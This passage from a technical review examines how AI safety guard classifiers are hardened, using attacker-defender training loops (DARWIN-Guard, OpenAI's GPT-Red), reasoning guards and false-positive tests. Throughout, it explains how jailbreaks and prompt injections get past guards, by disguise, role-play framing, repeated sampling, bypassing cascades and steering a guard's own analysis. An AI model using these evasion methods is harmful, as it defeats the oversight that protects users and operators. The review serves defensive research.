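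Later guards kept the attack success rate of earlier attackers low. This is good evidence that the guard had not forgotten old attacks, but weaker evidence that it was secure, because the early attackers had only a quarter of the strategies in the final pool, and the final guard had trained on all of them.

Operators most need to know how the last attacker does against the last guard, since real attackers can study the version in use. Qi and colleagues draw their conclusions mainly from the other pairings and from held-out attacks. The last guard had trained against this same attacker and its 200 strategies, so even a low ASR in that pairing would not show how well the guard resists a new attacker with different strategies, which would be a harder test. DARWIN-Attack succeeded on more than 98% of requests against the original Qwen3Guard, so the loop started with many weaknesses to repair.

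### Attack families that the loop never used

To test the guard on unfamiliar attacks, Qi and colleagues kept entire families of disguises out of the attacker's pool, its chat-model tests and the guard's training. They defined each family by how the attack works, not its wording, and removed close matches with a similarity check and by hand. They then applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the system, and kept the prompts that preserved the original intent.

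The share of these prompts that got past the guard fell from 54% to 26% over the loop. This is the strongest evidence that the guard learned something beyond the disguises it trained on, because the families differ in mechanism, whereas AgentRedGuard's held-out attacks shared many surface features with its training data.

The remaining 26% miss rate is still high. The same guard misses only 5% of harmful prompts on the nine public benchmarks, so its miss rate is about five times as high when the disguises are unfamiliar. The 26% is also per prompt, so ten independent attempts per request would give an ASR of about 95%.

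Qi and colleagues generated the held-out prompts once and tested every version of the guard on the same set, without revising the prompts it blocked. The fall from 54% to 26% therefore measures how training transfers to unfamiliar attacks that don't adapt to the guard. Qwen3Guard's earlier training may also have included some of these attack families, since Qi and colleagues could exclude them only from DARWIN-Guard's training.

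### Loops that train the main model

OpenAI has run a much larger loop, with the main model as the defender. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it to write prompt injections and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks. Training this attacker, called GPT-Red, took about as much computing power as the whole reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

In each exercise, a defending model works on a task such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red may change one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result or the body of an email. It can test drafts on the defender and see its responses before submitting a final version. GPT-Red receives a reward if the final version achieves its goal within the rules, and the defender receives one if it ignores the attack and completes the task. The system then updates both models.

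Smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues directly support training inside the loop. They trained one defender against an attacker that learned alongside it, and others against attackers that did not learn, some of which could still test their attempts on the defender and revise them. On held-out tests, the defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Simple attacks, such as fake system messages, appeared early in the run, while more elaborate ones, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later. Stopping the loop before then would have trained the defender only against simple attacks.

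In the same experiments, an attacker trained with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which made it less useful for training the defender. When only the attacker was learning, it became good at beating that defender and worse at beating others. To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine of them, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the rest, which suggests that the attacker was exploiting flaws specific to each defender. DARWIN-Guard's loop has only one guard at a time, so the variety in its attacks has to come from the strategy pool.

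Later versions of OpenAI's attacker were better than earlier ones at beating nearly every saved version of the defender. DARWIN's encouraging finding is instead that later guards resist earlier attackers. Both can be true of the same loop if each side improves, so neither finding shows which side is ahead at the end.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists new attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Because the attacks had already been written, this step is closer to static augmentation with an unusually strong attacker than to the live exercise above. Over a longer period it does form a loop, since OpenAI has used successively stronger attackers to train each model since GPT-5.2, and each new model is harder for the next attacker to break.

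The results depend heavily on the test:

- On a set of fixed injections that people had written for a 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after the researchers corrected one grading error.
- When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario and could query the model, its success rate was below 4%.
- On attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, the model's success rate at defending itself was above 50% and reached 89% at best.

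The held-out sets were deliberately difficult. For one, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out every agentic coding task. Some of the remaining failures may come from grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge can keep any model below 100%.

The figure of under 4% comes from an attacker that adapts, which makes it more informative than a figure from replayed prompts. But it is an average over attempts, so it may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. GPT-Red also generated the attacks used to train the model. An attacker that uses different methods might do better, and the lower scores on held-out tasks suggest this is possible.

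The design of this loop carries over to guards, particularly the learning attacker, the use of several defenders and the separate tests for new attacks and new tasks. These numbers don't carry over directly, because GPT-5.6 can read an injected instruction, recognise that it conflicts with the user's request and continue the task. A guard has to classify the text it is given, usually with far fewer parameters.

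### An outside attacker against models trained in loops

Two other projects trained a chat model and its attacker together. *MAGIC* trains an attacker to rewrite harmful requests more deceptively and a defender to refuse them without refusing ordinary ones. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* first uses GPT-4o to collect ideas for its attacker from research papers on jailbreaks. In the first round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against RR, a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks.

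Qi and colleagues attacked the released models from both projects with DARWIN-Attack. They allowed 60 queries per request.

| Defender | ASR | Average queries used |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 2.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 12.5 |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment, based on RR | 92% | 20.6 |

All four had trained against an attacker trying to defeat them, but failed almost completely against a different one. This is direct evidence that a loop can improve robustness only to the attacks its own attacker finds.

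Qi and colleagues give no results for the same models before hardening, so this doesn't show that the training was useless. Some defenders do seem to have been harder to attack, judging by the number of queries. The first defender in the table may have had the weakest result because DARWIN-Attack tests strategies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before admitting them to its pool, and this defender is a hardened version of a model of the same family and size.

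Qi and colleagues did not run the equivalent test on DARWIN-Guard, in which an attacker from another project could query the final guard. Their cross-stage results use successive versions of the attacker used to train the guard, and their held-out attacks do not adapt to it.

### How much searching each side can afford

The guard's training covers only a small search for each prompt. DARWIN-Guard's whole run kept 5,000 disguised prompts, each found in at most 20 attempts, so the search took at most 100,000 queries to the guard, not counting rewrites that the filter discarded. An attacker with the guard's weights could make more queries than that to find a single suffix, since GCG uses 256,000.

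An attacker without the weights is more limited but can still search harder than the attacker used in training. Qi and colleagues allow DARWIN-Attack up to 60 queries per request in evaluation, three times its limit during training. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, attempts that built on the defender's earlier responses succeeded more often than independent attempts, and this advantage grew as the number of queries increased. Testing a defender only with many independent prompts will therefore overstate its safety against an attacker who learns from its refusals.

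OpenAI's work on GPT-Red shows that a defender can also search on a very large scale, using computing power that few attackers could match. A developer can use every weakness it finds to protect all users at once, while each attacker has to search alone unless attackers share their results. But the developer has to repair weaknesses across every topic and disguise, and an attacker needs only one that still works. Public weights make this imbalance worse because the developer can't learn from attempts it doesn't see.

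Restricting users who often trigger a monitor, as Shah and colleagues suggest, may hinder attackers with fewer resources than another round of training would take. If a hosted service blocks an account after five flagged prompts, an attacker who needs 20 attempts has to find new accounts, and the operator gets examples for the next round of training. This works only if the guard flags the failed attempts.

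### Keeping old defences and deciding when to stop

A guard trained only on its newest mistakes may stop catching older attacks. Neural networks often forget earlier training because nothing in the new examples penalises errors on the old ones. DARWIN-Guard's results show no sign of serious forgetting, likely because the attacker's pool of strategies only grows, so old strategies can return in any later round. If the guard starts to miss one, the attacker can find it again and add those attacks back to the training data. The undisguised prompts in each round similarly help the guard keep handling ordinary requests correctly.

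When their attackers move on to new methods, developers need to keep the old attacks. A simple approach is to save a sample from every round and mix some of it into later training. Another sample should be kept only for testing, because a guard that has memorised its training prompts will pass a test on them even if it now misses close variants. Saving the attackers as well as their prompts allows a stronger test, since an old attacker can search for new weaknesses in the current guard.

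Qi and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at 20. The ASR on their held-out attacks was still falling when training ended, so more rounds might have helped. A developer without a fixed limit has several signs to watch, and each can mislead:

- A falling attack success rate may mean that the guard has improved or that the attacker is repeating itself. Wallace and colleagues' attacker had repeated dips in its success rate as the defender learned to resist one approach, followed by recoveries when it found another. Someone who stopped at a dip would have overestimated the defender.
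- A rising false positive rate on disguised harmless prompts suggests that the guard is learning the style of the attacks.
- A growing share of invalid attacks among the apparent successes means that the loop is mostly producing labelling errors. People need to read a fresh sample in each round to notice this.
- A held-out ASR that no longer falls suggests that further rounds teach the guard only about attacks in the current pool. A new source of strategies is likely to help more than another round with the old ones.

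The held-out ASR is the most useful of these for deciding when to stop, but using it this way makes it less useful as a final result, because the chosen version will be one that happened to do well on those particular attacks. A developer therefore needs two separate groups of held-out attack families, one to choose the version and one to test it after training ends.

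## Training a guard to reason before it decides

Besides retraining a guard model on new attacks, developers can train it as a reasoning guard, which writes out an analysis of the request before labeling it. Its label can then depend on a plain description of the request as well as on the disguised text. Developers report large gains on disguised prompts, but in controlled comparisons, guards trained on labels alone achieved most or all of the same gains.

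### Why an analysis might help

Llama Guard computes its verdict, a single token, in one pass over the prompt. A reasoning guard makes another pass for each token of its analysis, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For example, a prompt might tell a detective story whose character needs twenty fake reviews of a rival café. If the guard first writes that the story asks for fake reviews, the label can depend on that sentence, which looks much like a plain harmful request, and guards recognise plain requests more easily.

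Lin and colleagues split the guard's output for a prompt $x$ into an analysis $r$ and a label $y$, so its probability has two factors:

$$P(r,y\mid x)=P(r\mid x)\times P(y\mid r,x)$$

A guard that reasons first writes an analysis of the prompt and then labels it, so its detection rate depends on both steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard names the harmful request in 90% of its analyses. If it flags the prompt 98% of the time when it names the request and 30% of the time when it doesn't, it flags 91% of these prompts overall. If an attacker disguises the request so that the guard names it only 50% of the time, detection falls to 64%, even though the guard still labels the requests it names as well as before.

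*RSafe* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a guard to reason. Its developers expect reasoning to make the guard more robust under attack, but whether it does depends on how well the guard analyzes attacks disguised in new ways.

### How GuardReasoner learned to reason

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to judge prompts, responses and refusals. They began with four labelled datasets, of which WildGuardMix was the largest. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked it to reason in small steps towards those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with about 460,000 reasoning steps in total.

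Liu and colleagues first trained the guard to reproduce both the reasoning and the labels. They then trained it on examples near its decision boundary. To find these, they had the guard answer each training example several times, with some randomness in its wording, and kept the examples it got right only some of the time. They found more with three further guards, each trained on a different part of the data. For the largest guard, this produced about 15,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output.

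The guard then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell=-\alpha\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^+,y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^-,y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $(r^+,y^+)$ is the output with the correct label and $(r^-,y^-)$ is the one with the wrong label. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the guard before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the guard's probability of the correct output, relative to $P_{\text{ref}}$, rises by more than its probability of the wrong one. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the guard close to $P_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples that the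 guard got wrong more often.

Both stages reward analyses that end in the right label, without checking whether the analysis led to the label. GPT-4o already had the answer when it wrote the examples. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) finds that guards' reasoning is often post hoc, meaning that it justifies a verdict it did not determine.

### Comparing GuardReasoner with guards trained on labels

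The table shows F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter guard at each stage, for two versions trained only on labels, and for WildGuard, which was also trained only on labels but starts from a different base model.

| Guard | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuardMix | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
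| Reasoning, all four datasets | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning and preference training | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.0 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 82.0 |

The reasoning guard beats the labels-only guard trained on the same four datasets by nearly 16 points, but the labels-only guard is a poor comparison. Adding three datasets cut its score on refusals from 87.7 to 56.6, which suggests a problem with the data mixture, perhaps because not every dataset labels refusals. The full method scores about two points higher than WildGuard. Preference training accounts for only 0.7 points of the final score.

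*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports a cleaner test, comparing guards built on the same base model and trained either with GuardReasoner's recipe or to give the verdict directly. The direct version was just as accurate. The paper suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning, or that the task may not require it. It tests robustness only to errors in the training labels, so its results don't show how either version performs under attack.

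Liu and colleagues argue that GuardReasoner is more robust to attacks because its gains are larger on benchmarks with adversarial prompts, citing a 5.4-point lead on ToxicChat. That lead is over GPT-4o instructed to reason step by step, so both models were reasoning. ToxicChat also consists mostly of ordinary conversation. On WildGuard's test set, where nearly half the prompts are disguised, GuardReasoner scored 89.2 and WildGuard 88.9.

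Developers may not need nearly as many examples as GuardReasoner used. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guards trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and only slowly beyond 5,000. GuardReasoner reports steady gains up to 127,544 examples, but the sizes of its smaller training sets show that each one leaves out a whole dataset. Leaving out BeaverTails lowered the largest guard's score on prompts by 2.5 points, while leaving out either of the two smallest datasets lowered it by about 0.2. The range of material seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

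### Reflect-Guard's recall on disguised prompts

Lin and colleagues tested disguised prompts more directly. To make Reflect-Guard, they took 1,000 prompts (773 of them harmful), half from WildGuardMix and half from AdvBench, and had GPT-4o-mini write a short "reflection" on each, identifying any disguise, the underlying intent and the evidence for that intent. They then trained Llama Guard 3 to write such a reflection before giving its verdict. The training adjusted only 0.5% of the model's parameters and took about an hour on one GPU.

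Additional trained versions of the guard separate the effect of the reflections from the effect of the extra training. The 796 disguised prompts come from WildGuard's test set.

| Version | Recall, disguised prompts | F1, all WildGuard prompts | Detection, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unchanged | 51.3% | 77.0 | 89.7% |
| Asked to reflect, no training | 48.7% | 76.1 | 89.7% |
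| Trained on labels only | 84.5% | 86.0 | 100% |
| Trained on reflections written without the label | 84.8% | 83.6 | 98.9% |
| Reflect-Guard | 92.1% | 84.2 | 98.2% |

Reflect-Guard's recall is 40.8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, but training on the same 1,000 labels alone accounts for 33.2 of those points. The labels-only version also did better on the other two measures. Asking an untrained guard to reflect didn't help.

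Reasoning seems to account for the remaining 7.6 points, and examples from Lin and colleagues support this. One prompt asks a noir detective for an exhaustive background check and dismisses privacy as irrelevant to the story. The labels-only version missed it, but Reflect-Guard identified the role-play and the invasive request behind it.

However, the extra recall came with many more false alarms. The reported precision and recall imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged about 7% of the disguised harmless prompts, the labels-only version about 17% and Reflect-Guard about 28%. Compared with the labels-only version, Reflect-Guard caught roughly 26 more attacks and flagged roughly 50 more harmless prompts. One of its errors was to flag a request for an editor's critique of a controversial academic article, which it should have allowed if its analysis had really separated the request from the role-play.

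Lin and colleagues reply that reflections did more than lower the threshold, because the guard became slightly less likely to flag undisguised prompts. They conclude that it learned to recognise adversarial framing. That fits the figures, but a guard should not treat such framing as evidence of harm, and disguised harmless prompts should teach it not to. Harmful prompts made up more than three-quarters of the training data, so the guard had few chances to learn this. It would be fairer to compare recall after setting the labels-only version's threshold so that it also flagged 28% of disguised harmless prompts.

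The reflections written without the correct label added almost nothing to recall on disguised prompts, so the extra 7.6 points depended on showing the teacher that label. The comparison also used only one training run per version.

### Applying a policy written at run time

Reasoning has clearer benefits when the guard has to apply rules it wasn't trained on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy from the operator each time it runs, so the operator can forbid a new kind of content by editing the policy, without retraining the model. In the set-up that *CourtGuard* (2026) describes for the 20-billion-parameter version, one message contains the full written policy, another contains the prompt and response to judge, and a setting fixes the amount of reasoning. The model returns its analysis and its final decision separately.

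Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested several models on this task using two benchmarks. One adds new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The other widens or narrows existing categories. Qwen3 can run with its reasoning switched on or off, so the test compares the same model in both modes. The figures are F1 scores.

| Model | New rules | Changed categories |
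|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 49 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 92 | 71 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 81 | 66 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 95 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 77 | 67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 91 | 75 |

Reasoning helped both Qwen models, but it helped the smaller one far more. gpt-oss-safeguard missed 36% of the content the new rules forbade. On the changed categories, it caught 95% of the forbidden content, but only 52% of what it flagged was forbidden.

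YuFeng-XGuard performed nearly as well as the reasoning models, although it gives its label first. Its developers had trained it on texts paired with invented rules, some of which reversed the text's original label, so training had already taught it a skill for which the other models relied on reasoning at run time. The developers also built both benchmarks, which may favour their guard. The tests include no attacker, so they measure how well a guard follows a policy, not how hard it is to fool.

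### What reasoning costs at run time

GuardReasoner's largest version averages 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the labels-only version. Liu and colleagues report that time per query rose from 13.9 to 35.8 milliseconds on one H100 GPU and that training took about 43% more GPU time. They call the extra time tolerable.

The 35.8 milliseconds must be an average over many queries processed together, not the time one user waits. Writing 260 tokens in that time would require over 7,000 tokens a second, far faster than a model of this size can write a single answer on that hardware. At an assumed 100 tokens a second for one answer, the user would wait 2.6 seconds before the main model started to reply.

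Reflections are shorter. Lin and colleagues put them at 50 to 100 tokens and call this overhead negligible, though ordinary Llama Guard reaches a verdict in one token. The overhead multiplies if a guard checks a response repeatedly while the main model is writing it. A guard that wrote 260 tokens after every 50 tokens of a 1,000-token reply would write 5,200 tokens, about five times the length of the reply.

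An operator could send the reasoning guard only the prompts that a fast classifier cannot classify with high confidence. If those were 5% of traffic, the analyses would average 13 tokens per prompt over all prompts. But an attacker could bypass the reasoning guard with a prompt that the fast classifier confidently labels safe.

### YuFeng-XGuard decides first and explains afterwards

YuFeng-XGuard avoids the delay by reversing the order. Its first token is the label, which is either "safe" or one of 28 categories of risk, and the token's probability serves as the score. The operator can set a different threshold for each category. If someone needs an explanation, for an audit or an appeal, the guard continues writing. In the notation used above, it computes

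$$P(y,r\mid x)=P(y\mid x)\times P(r\mid y,x)$$

The label no longer depends on the analysis, so the explanation can't correct a wrong label. The developers argue that training on explanations still improves the labels, because the guard learns to make decisions it can justify. Testing this claim would require a version trained without explanations.

On three benchmarks of fixed attacks, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an average F1 score of 97.6 for its guard, against 93.7 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode and 92.4 for gpt-oss-safeguard. A very small version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 97.2. The best scores therefore came from guards that decide before they explain. The lead is largest on the attack portion of S-Eval, a dataset that was an important source of YuFeng-XGuard's training data and categories.

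YuFeng-XGuard did far worse against an attacker that could revise its prompts. Qi and colleagues tested it with DARWIN-Attack, which combines disguises and adjusts them after each refusal. The attack got past the guard on 99.2% of HarmBench's goals within 60 queries, and needed 3.7 queries on average. On AdvBench, its success rate was 96.7%.

DARWIN-Attack may have needed little disguise to get some HarmBench prompts past the guard. In a separate test by Qi and colleagues, YuFeng-XGuard flagged only 75.5% of harmful HarmBench prompts. Many of those it missed may involve copyright, which HarmBench covers and the guard's default policy does not. Even if a quarter of the prompts would have passed anyway, DARWIN-Attack still succeeded on nearly all the rest.

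Qi and colleagues used only the guard's first decision and never generated the explanation. Generating it would not have changed the label unless the operator had a second system read the explanation and overrule the guard. The 99.2% result shows that training on explanations did not make this guard's quick decisions robust to DARWIN-Attack, but it doesn't show how robust a guard that reasons first would be.

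### A reasoning classifier for one forbidden subject

In an earlier project, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a reasoning classifier against attackers who adapted. They tried to stop a chat model from helping only with making a bomb, which they expected to be easier than enforcing a broad policy. The attackers had no access to the weights but knew the classifier's instructions and could see the probabilities it gave to its most likely tokens. Human judges decided whether an answer contained enough detail to be dangerous.

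Their classifier, CoT-4o, was GPT-4o with written instructions and no further training. It read the whole conversation and answered a checklist, starting with whether the text tried to manipulate it. The researchers marked the conversation's boundaries with random identifiers and capitalized all its text so that the model could distinguish it from its own instructions. A separate program then checked the answers and blocked the reply if any of them indicated danger or the format was wrong.

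To compare classifiers, Wang and colleagues lowered each one's threshold until it blocked every successful jailbreak, then measured how many ordinary requests it refused. They considered a classifier broken if it refused more than 5% of them. The table shows these refusal rates for three of the six classifiers.

| Attack | Llama Guard 2, full instructions | GPT-4o, HarmBench instructions | CoT-4o |
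|---|---|---|---|
| 321 existing jailbreaks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PAIR, adapted to the classifier | 6.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| One hand-written scenario | 18.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Prompt injection | 36.5% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Optimised suffix | 23.5% | not tested | 0.1% |

CoT-4o withstood four kinds of attack, including thousands of adaptive attempts with PAIR, but one of the 321 existing jailbreaks consistently got past it. The other five classifiers blocked all 321. CoT-4o's 100% figure reflects the one jailbreak it missed. It writes an analysis and then a yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and the only way to block that jailbreak was to refuse everything.

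People also made more than 3,000 attempts to attack the system in a public challenge, and six worked. The researchers used those six to improve the instructions, so at least some of the attempts tested a weaker version than the one in the table. For PAIR, the researchers read only a selection of suspicious replies, so they could have missed a successful attack.

The results are encouraging for a reasoning guard, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o with HarmBench's instructions saw only the main model's reply and lacked CoT-4o's boundary markers and strict format check. Any of these differences could explain why prompt injection broke it but not CoT-4o. Wang and colleagues do report that reasoning made the classifier more reliable, especially with a checklist, and more resistant to optimised suffixes. A likely reason is that an attacker can't directly optimise the probability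 of the final verdict when it depends on a long text the classifier hasn't written yet.

### The analysis as a new target

A reasoning guard writes its analysis after processing the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to influence the analysis as well as the label. One way is to include instructions to the guard in that text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a prompt injection broke all five other classifiers and did the most damage to the one based on GPT-4o, which had resisted PAIR and the hand-written scenario. A more capable model is better at following instructions, including those in the text it is supposed to judge.

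A disguised prompt can also mislead the guard's analysis without giving the guard any instructions. Reflect-Guard missed 103 harmful prompts in WildGuard's test set, typically after concluding in its reflections that the intent was educational or harmless. Four of the five JailbreakBench prompts it missed had elaborate settings, such as a novelist researching a thriller. Once the guard has written that a request is educational, it uses that statement as evidence for the label "safe".

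An attacker can also exploit random variation in a guard's verdicts. GuardReasoner's second training stage relied on prompts that the same guard labelled correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. If a guard uses random sampling and lets a harmful prompt through 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Lin and colleagues avoid this by having the guard always choose its most probable next token. This makes the verdict repeatable, although a small change of wording may still alter it.

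Operators also have to decide what happens when the guard doesn't reach a clear verdict. Reflect-Guard stops after 150 tokens, and a confusing prompt could use them up before it reaches one. Blocking whenever the output is incomplete or malformed, as CoT-4o does, prevents attackers from exploiting this but causes some false alarms. The guard's analysis should stay hidden from users, because an attacker who can read it learns which part of a disguise failed and can change that part.

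Few published tests put an adaptive attacker against a guard that reasons before it decides. The scores for GuardReasoner and Reflect-Guard come from fixed prompts, and CoT-4o covered one subject and used a model from 2024. To measure what reasoning contributes, a tester could run one guard with and without its analysis, let the same attacker adapt to each version, and match the two on false positives and query budget. If the reasoning version lost its advantage as the number of queries grew, the analysis would mainly be slowing attackers down.

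## Measuring and reducing the false positives that adversarial training adds

Training a guard on attacks often makes it flag more harmless prompts. Even an increase of one percentage point in this false positive rate matters, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The size of the increase depends heavily on which harmless prompts the developer adds to the training data along with the attacks.

### How a guard learns to flag the form of a prompt

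If role-play or odd formatting appears in training mostly with the label "unsafe", a guard may flag the form itself, as in the earlier example of the detective story. It may also learn to flag a single word. Suppose "ignore" appears in 990 harmful training prompts and 10 harmless ones (invented numbers). Flagging every prompt that contains the word would be right 99% of the time, so training pushes the guard towards that rule. It will then flag a programmer's question about whether a compiler warning is safe to ignore. Tests on attacks don't reveal this shortcut, because attacks should be flagged anyway.

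In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built web pages with fake pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session has expired, whose buttons lead AI agents to a malicious site or download. With a small guard called WARD in place, the attacks succeeded in about 90% of runs. After the researchers fine-tuned WARD on the attack pages, none succeeded. They then replaced the text of the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links. Fine-tuning had raised WARD's false positive rate on these harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that see only a screenshot, and to 76.7% for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. On harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, the rate rose from zero to over 40%. The paper mentions no harmless pop-ups in the fine-tuning data, so the guard could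 do well in training by flagging any pop-up.

### NotInject and PIGuard

In *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built NotInject to test for this problem. It has 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. The preprint, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), explains how they chose the words. They ranked words by frequency separately in a set of injections and a set of harmless prompts, then listed those that ranked much higher in the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand.

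The table converts the preprint's accuracy figures into error rates. The "other harmless prompts" come from two general benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
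| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

NotInject contains only harmless prompts, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 100%, although Li and Liu describe accuracy below 60% as close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3 comes close to a perfect score but misses most of the attacks, since its developers didn't design it to detect injections. A NotInject score therefore means little without the guard's recall on attacks. Prompt Guard's 99.1% false positive rate is probably also partly due to its broad injection label, which Meta later dropped.

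PIGuard's developers first train the guard normally, then test it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so if the guard flags one, it must have learned to treat that token as a sign of an attack. The developers then use GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, add these prompts to the training data, and retrain the guard from scratch. The next table shows the effect of each step.

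| Training | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With added attacks in 17 formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Then fine-tuned on the harmless prompts | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| Retrained from scratch on all the data | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The 435 added attacks, which covered formats such as CSV files and emails, made up less than 1% of the training data but raised the false positive rate on NotInject by 11 points. Fine-tuning on the harmless prompts removed only about a third of that increase, while retraining from scratch more than reversed it. A shortcut may be hard to remove once a guard has learned it. If so, developers should add harmless prompts along with new attacks instead of waiting for complaints.

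The improvement on NotInject is probably larger than an operator would see, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test and the added training prompts using the same scheme of one to three suspicious words. On the other harmless prompts, PIGuard still flags 14.3%, slightly more than Protect AI v2. A third-party model card, *PIGuard onnx*, recommends raising the blocking threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.9 because the default blocks too much harmless text. Checking single tokens also misses any bias against longer patterns, such as a detective story or the layout of an audit log.

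Newer guards do better on NotInject, but most still flag more prompts as the number of suspicious words rises. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one and 3.5% of those with three (four out of 113).

### Training DARWIN-Guard without harmless prompts

DARWIN-Guard provides the most direct evidence that training on harmless prompts limits false positives. It is trained on both plain and disguised versions of harmful and harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues also trained one version without disguising the harmless prompts and another with no harmless prompts. They tested all three on PIQA, a set of everyday questions about physical objects, and JBB-Benign, the 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each version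 let through.

| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts not disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Without disguised harmless prompts in the training data, the false positive rate on PIQA rose from 1.2% to 18.5%, even though PIQA's questions contain no disguises. The guard may have treated the format of PIQA prompts, which list a question with its possible answers, as a disguise. Or it may have become more likely to flag any prompt. When the training data has no harmless prompts, every example is labeled "unsafe", and the guard can reduce its loss just by giving that label more often.

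Both reduced versions had higher unsafe recall than the full method, but choosing by recall alone would have favored the version that flags three-quarters of JBB-Benign. Qi and colleagues suggest that the higher recall may come from more cautious filtering rather than better recognition of intent. Their results support this, but they didn't settle the question by raising the reduced versions' thresholds to match the full method's false positive rate and then comparing recall.

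Even with the disguised harmless prompts, the full method flags one in five prompts in JBB-Benign. This is better than YuFeng-XGuard, which flags 41%, but an operator whose users often ask about sensitive subjects would still see many wrong refusals.

### Gamma-Guard's loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts

Accuracy on unaltered prompts can fall without a rise in false positives. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) left a guard's original parameters unchanged and trained small added modules, called adapters, to correct the distortions that attacks cause inside the network. The training set had only 600 examples, half of them adversarial. According to the abstract, accuracy under attack rose from at most 5% to about 95%, while accuracy on unaltered prompts fell by 8 points.

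The detailed results for Llama Guard 3 are less uniform. Averaged over 12 attacks, the model's accuracy rose from 3% to 94% on BeaverTails, from 2% to 92% on XSTest, and from 22% to 87% on AdvBench. The training examples came from the same three datasets, and the researchers didn't hold out any attack family, so these gains may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

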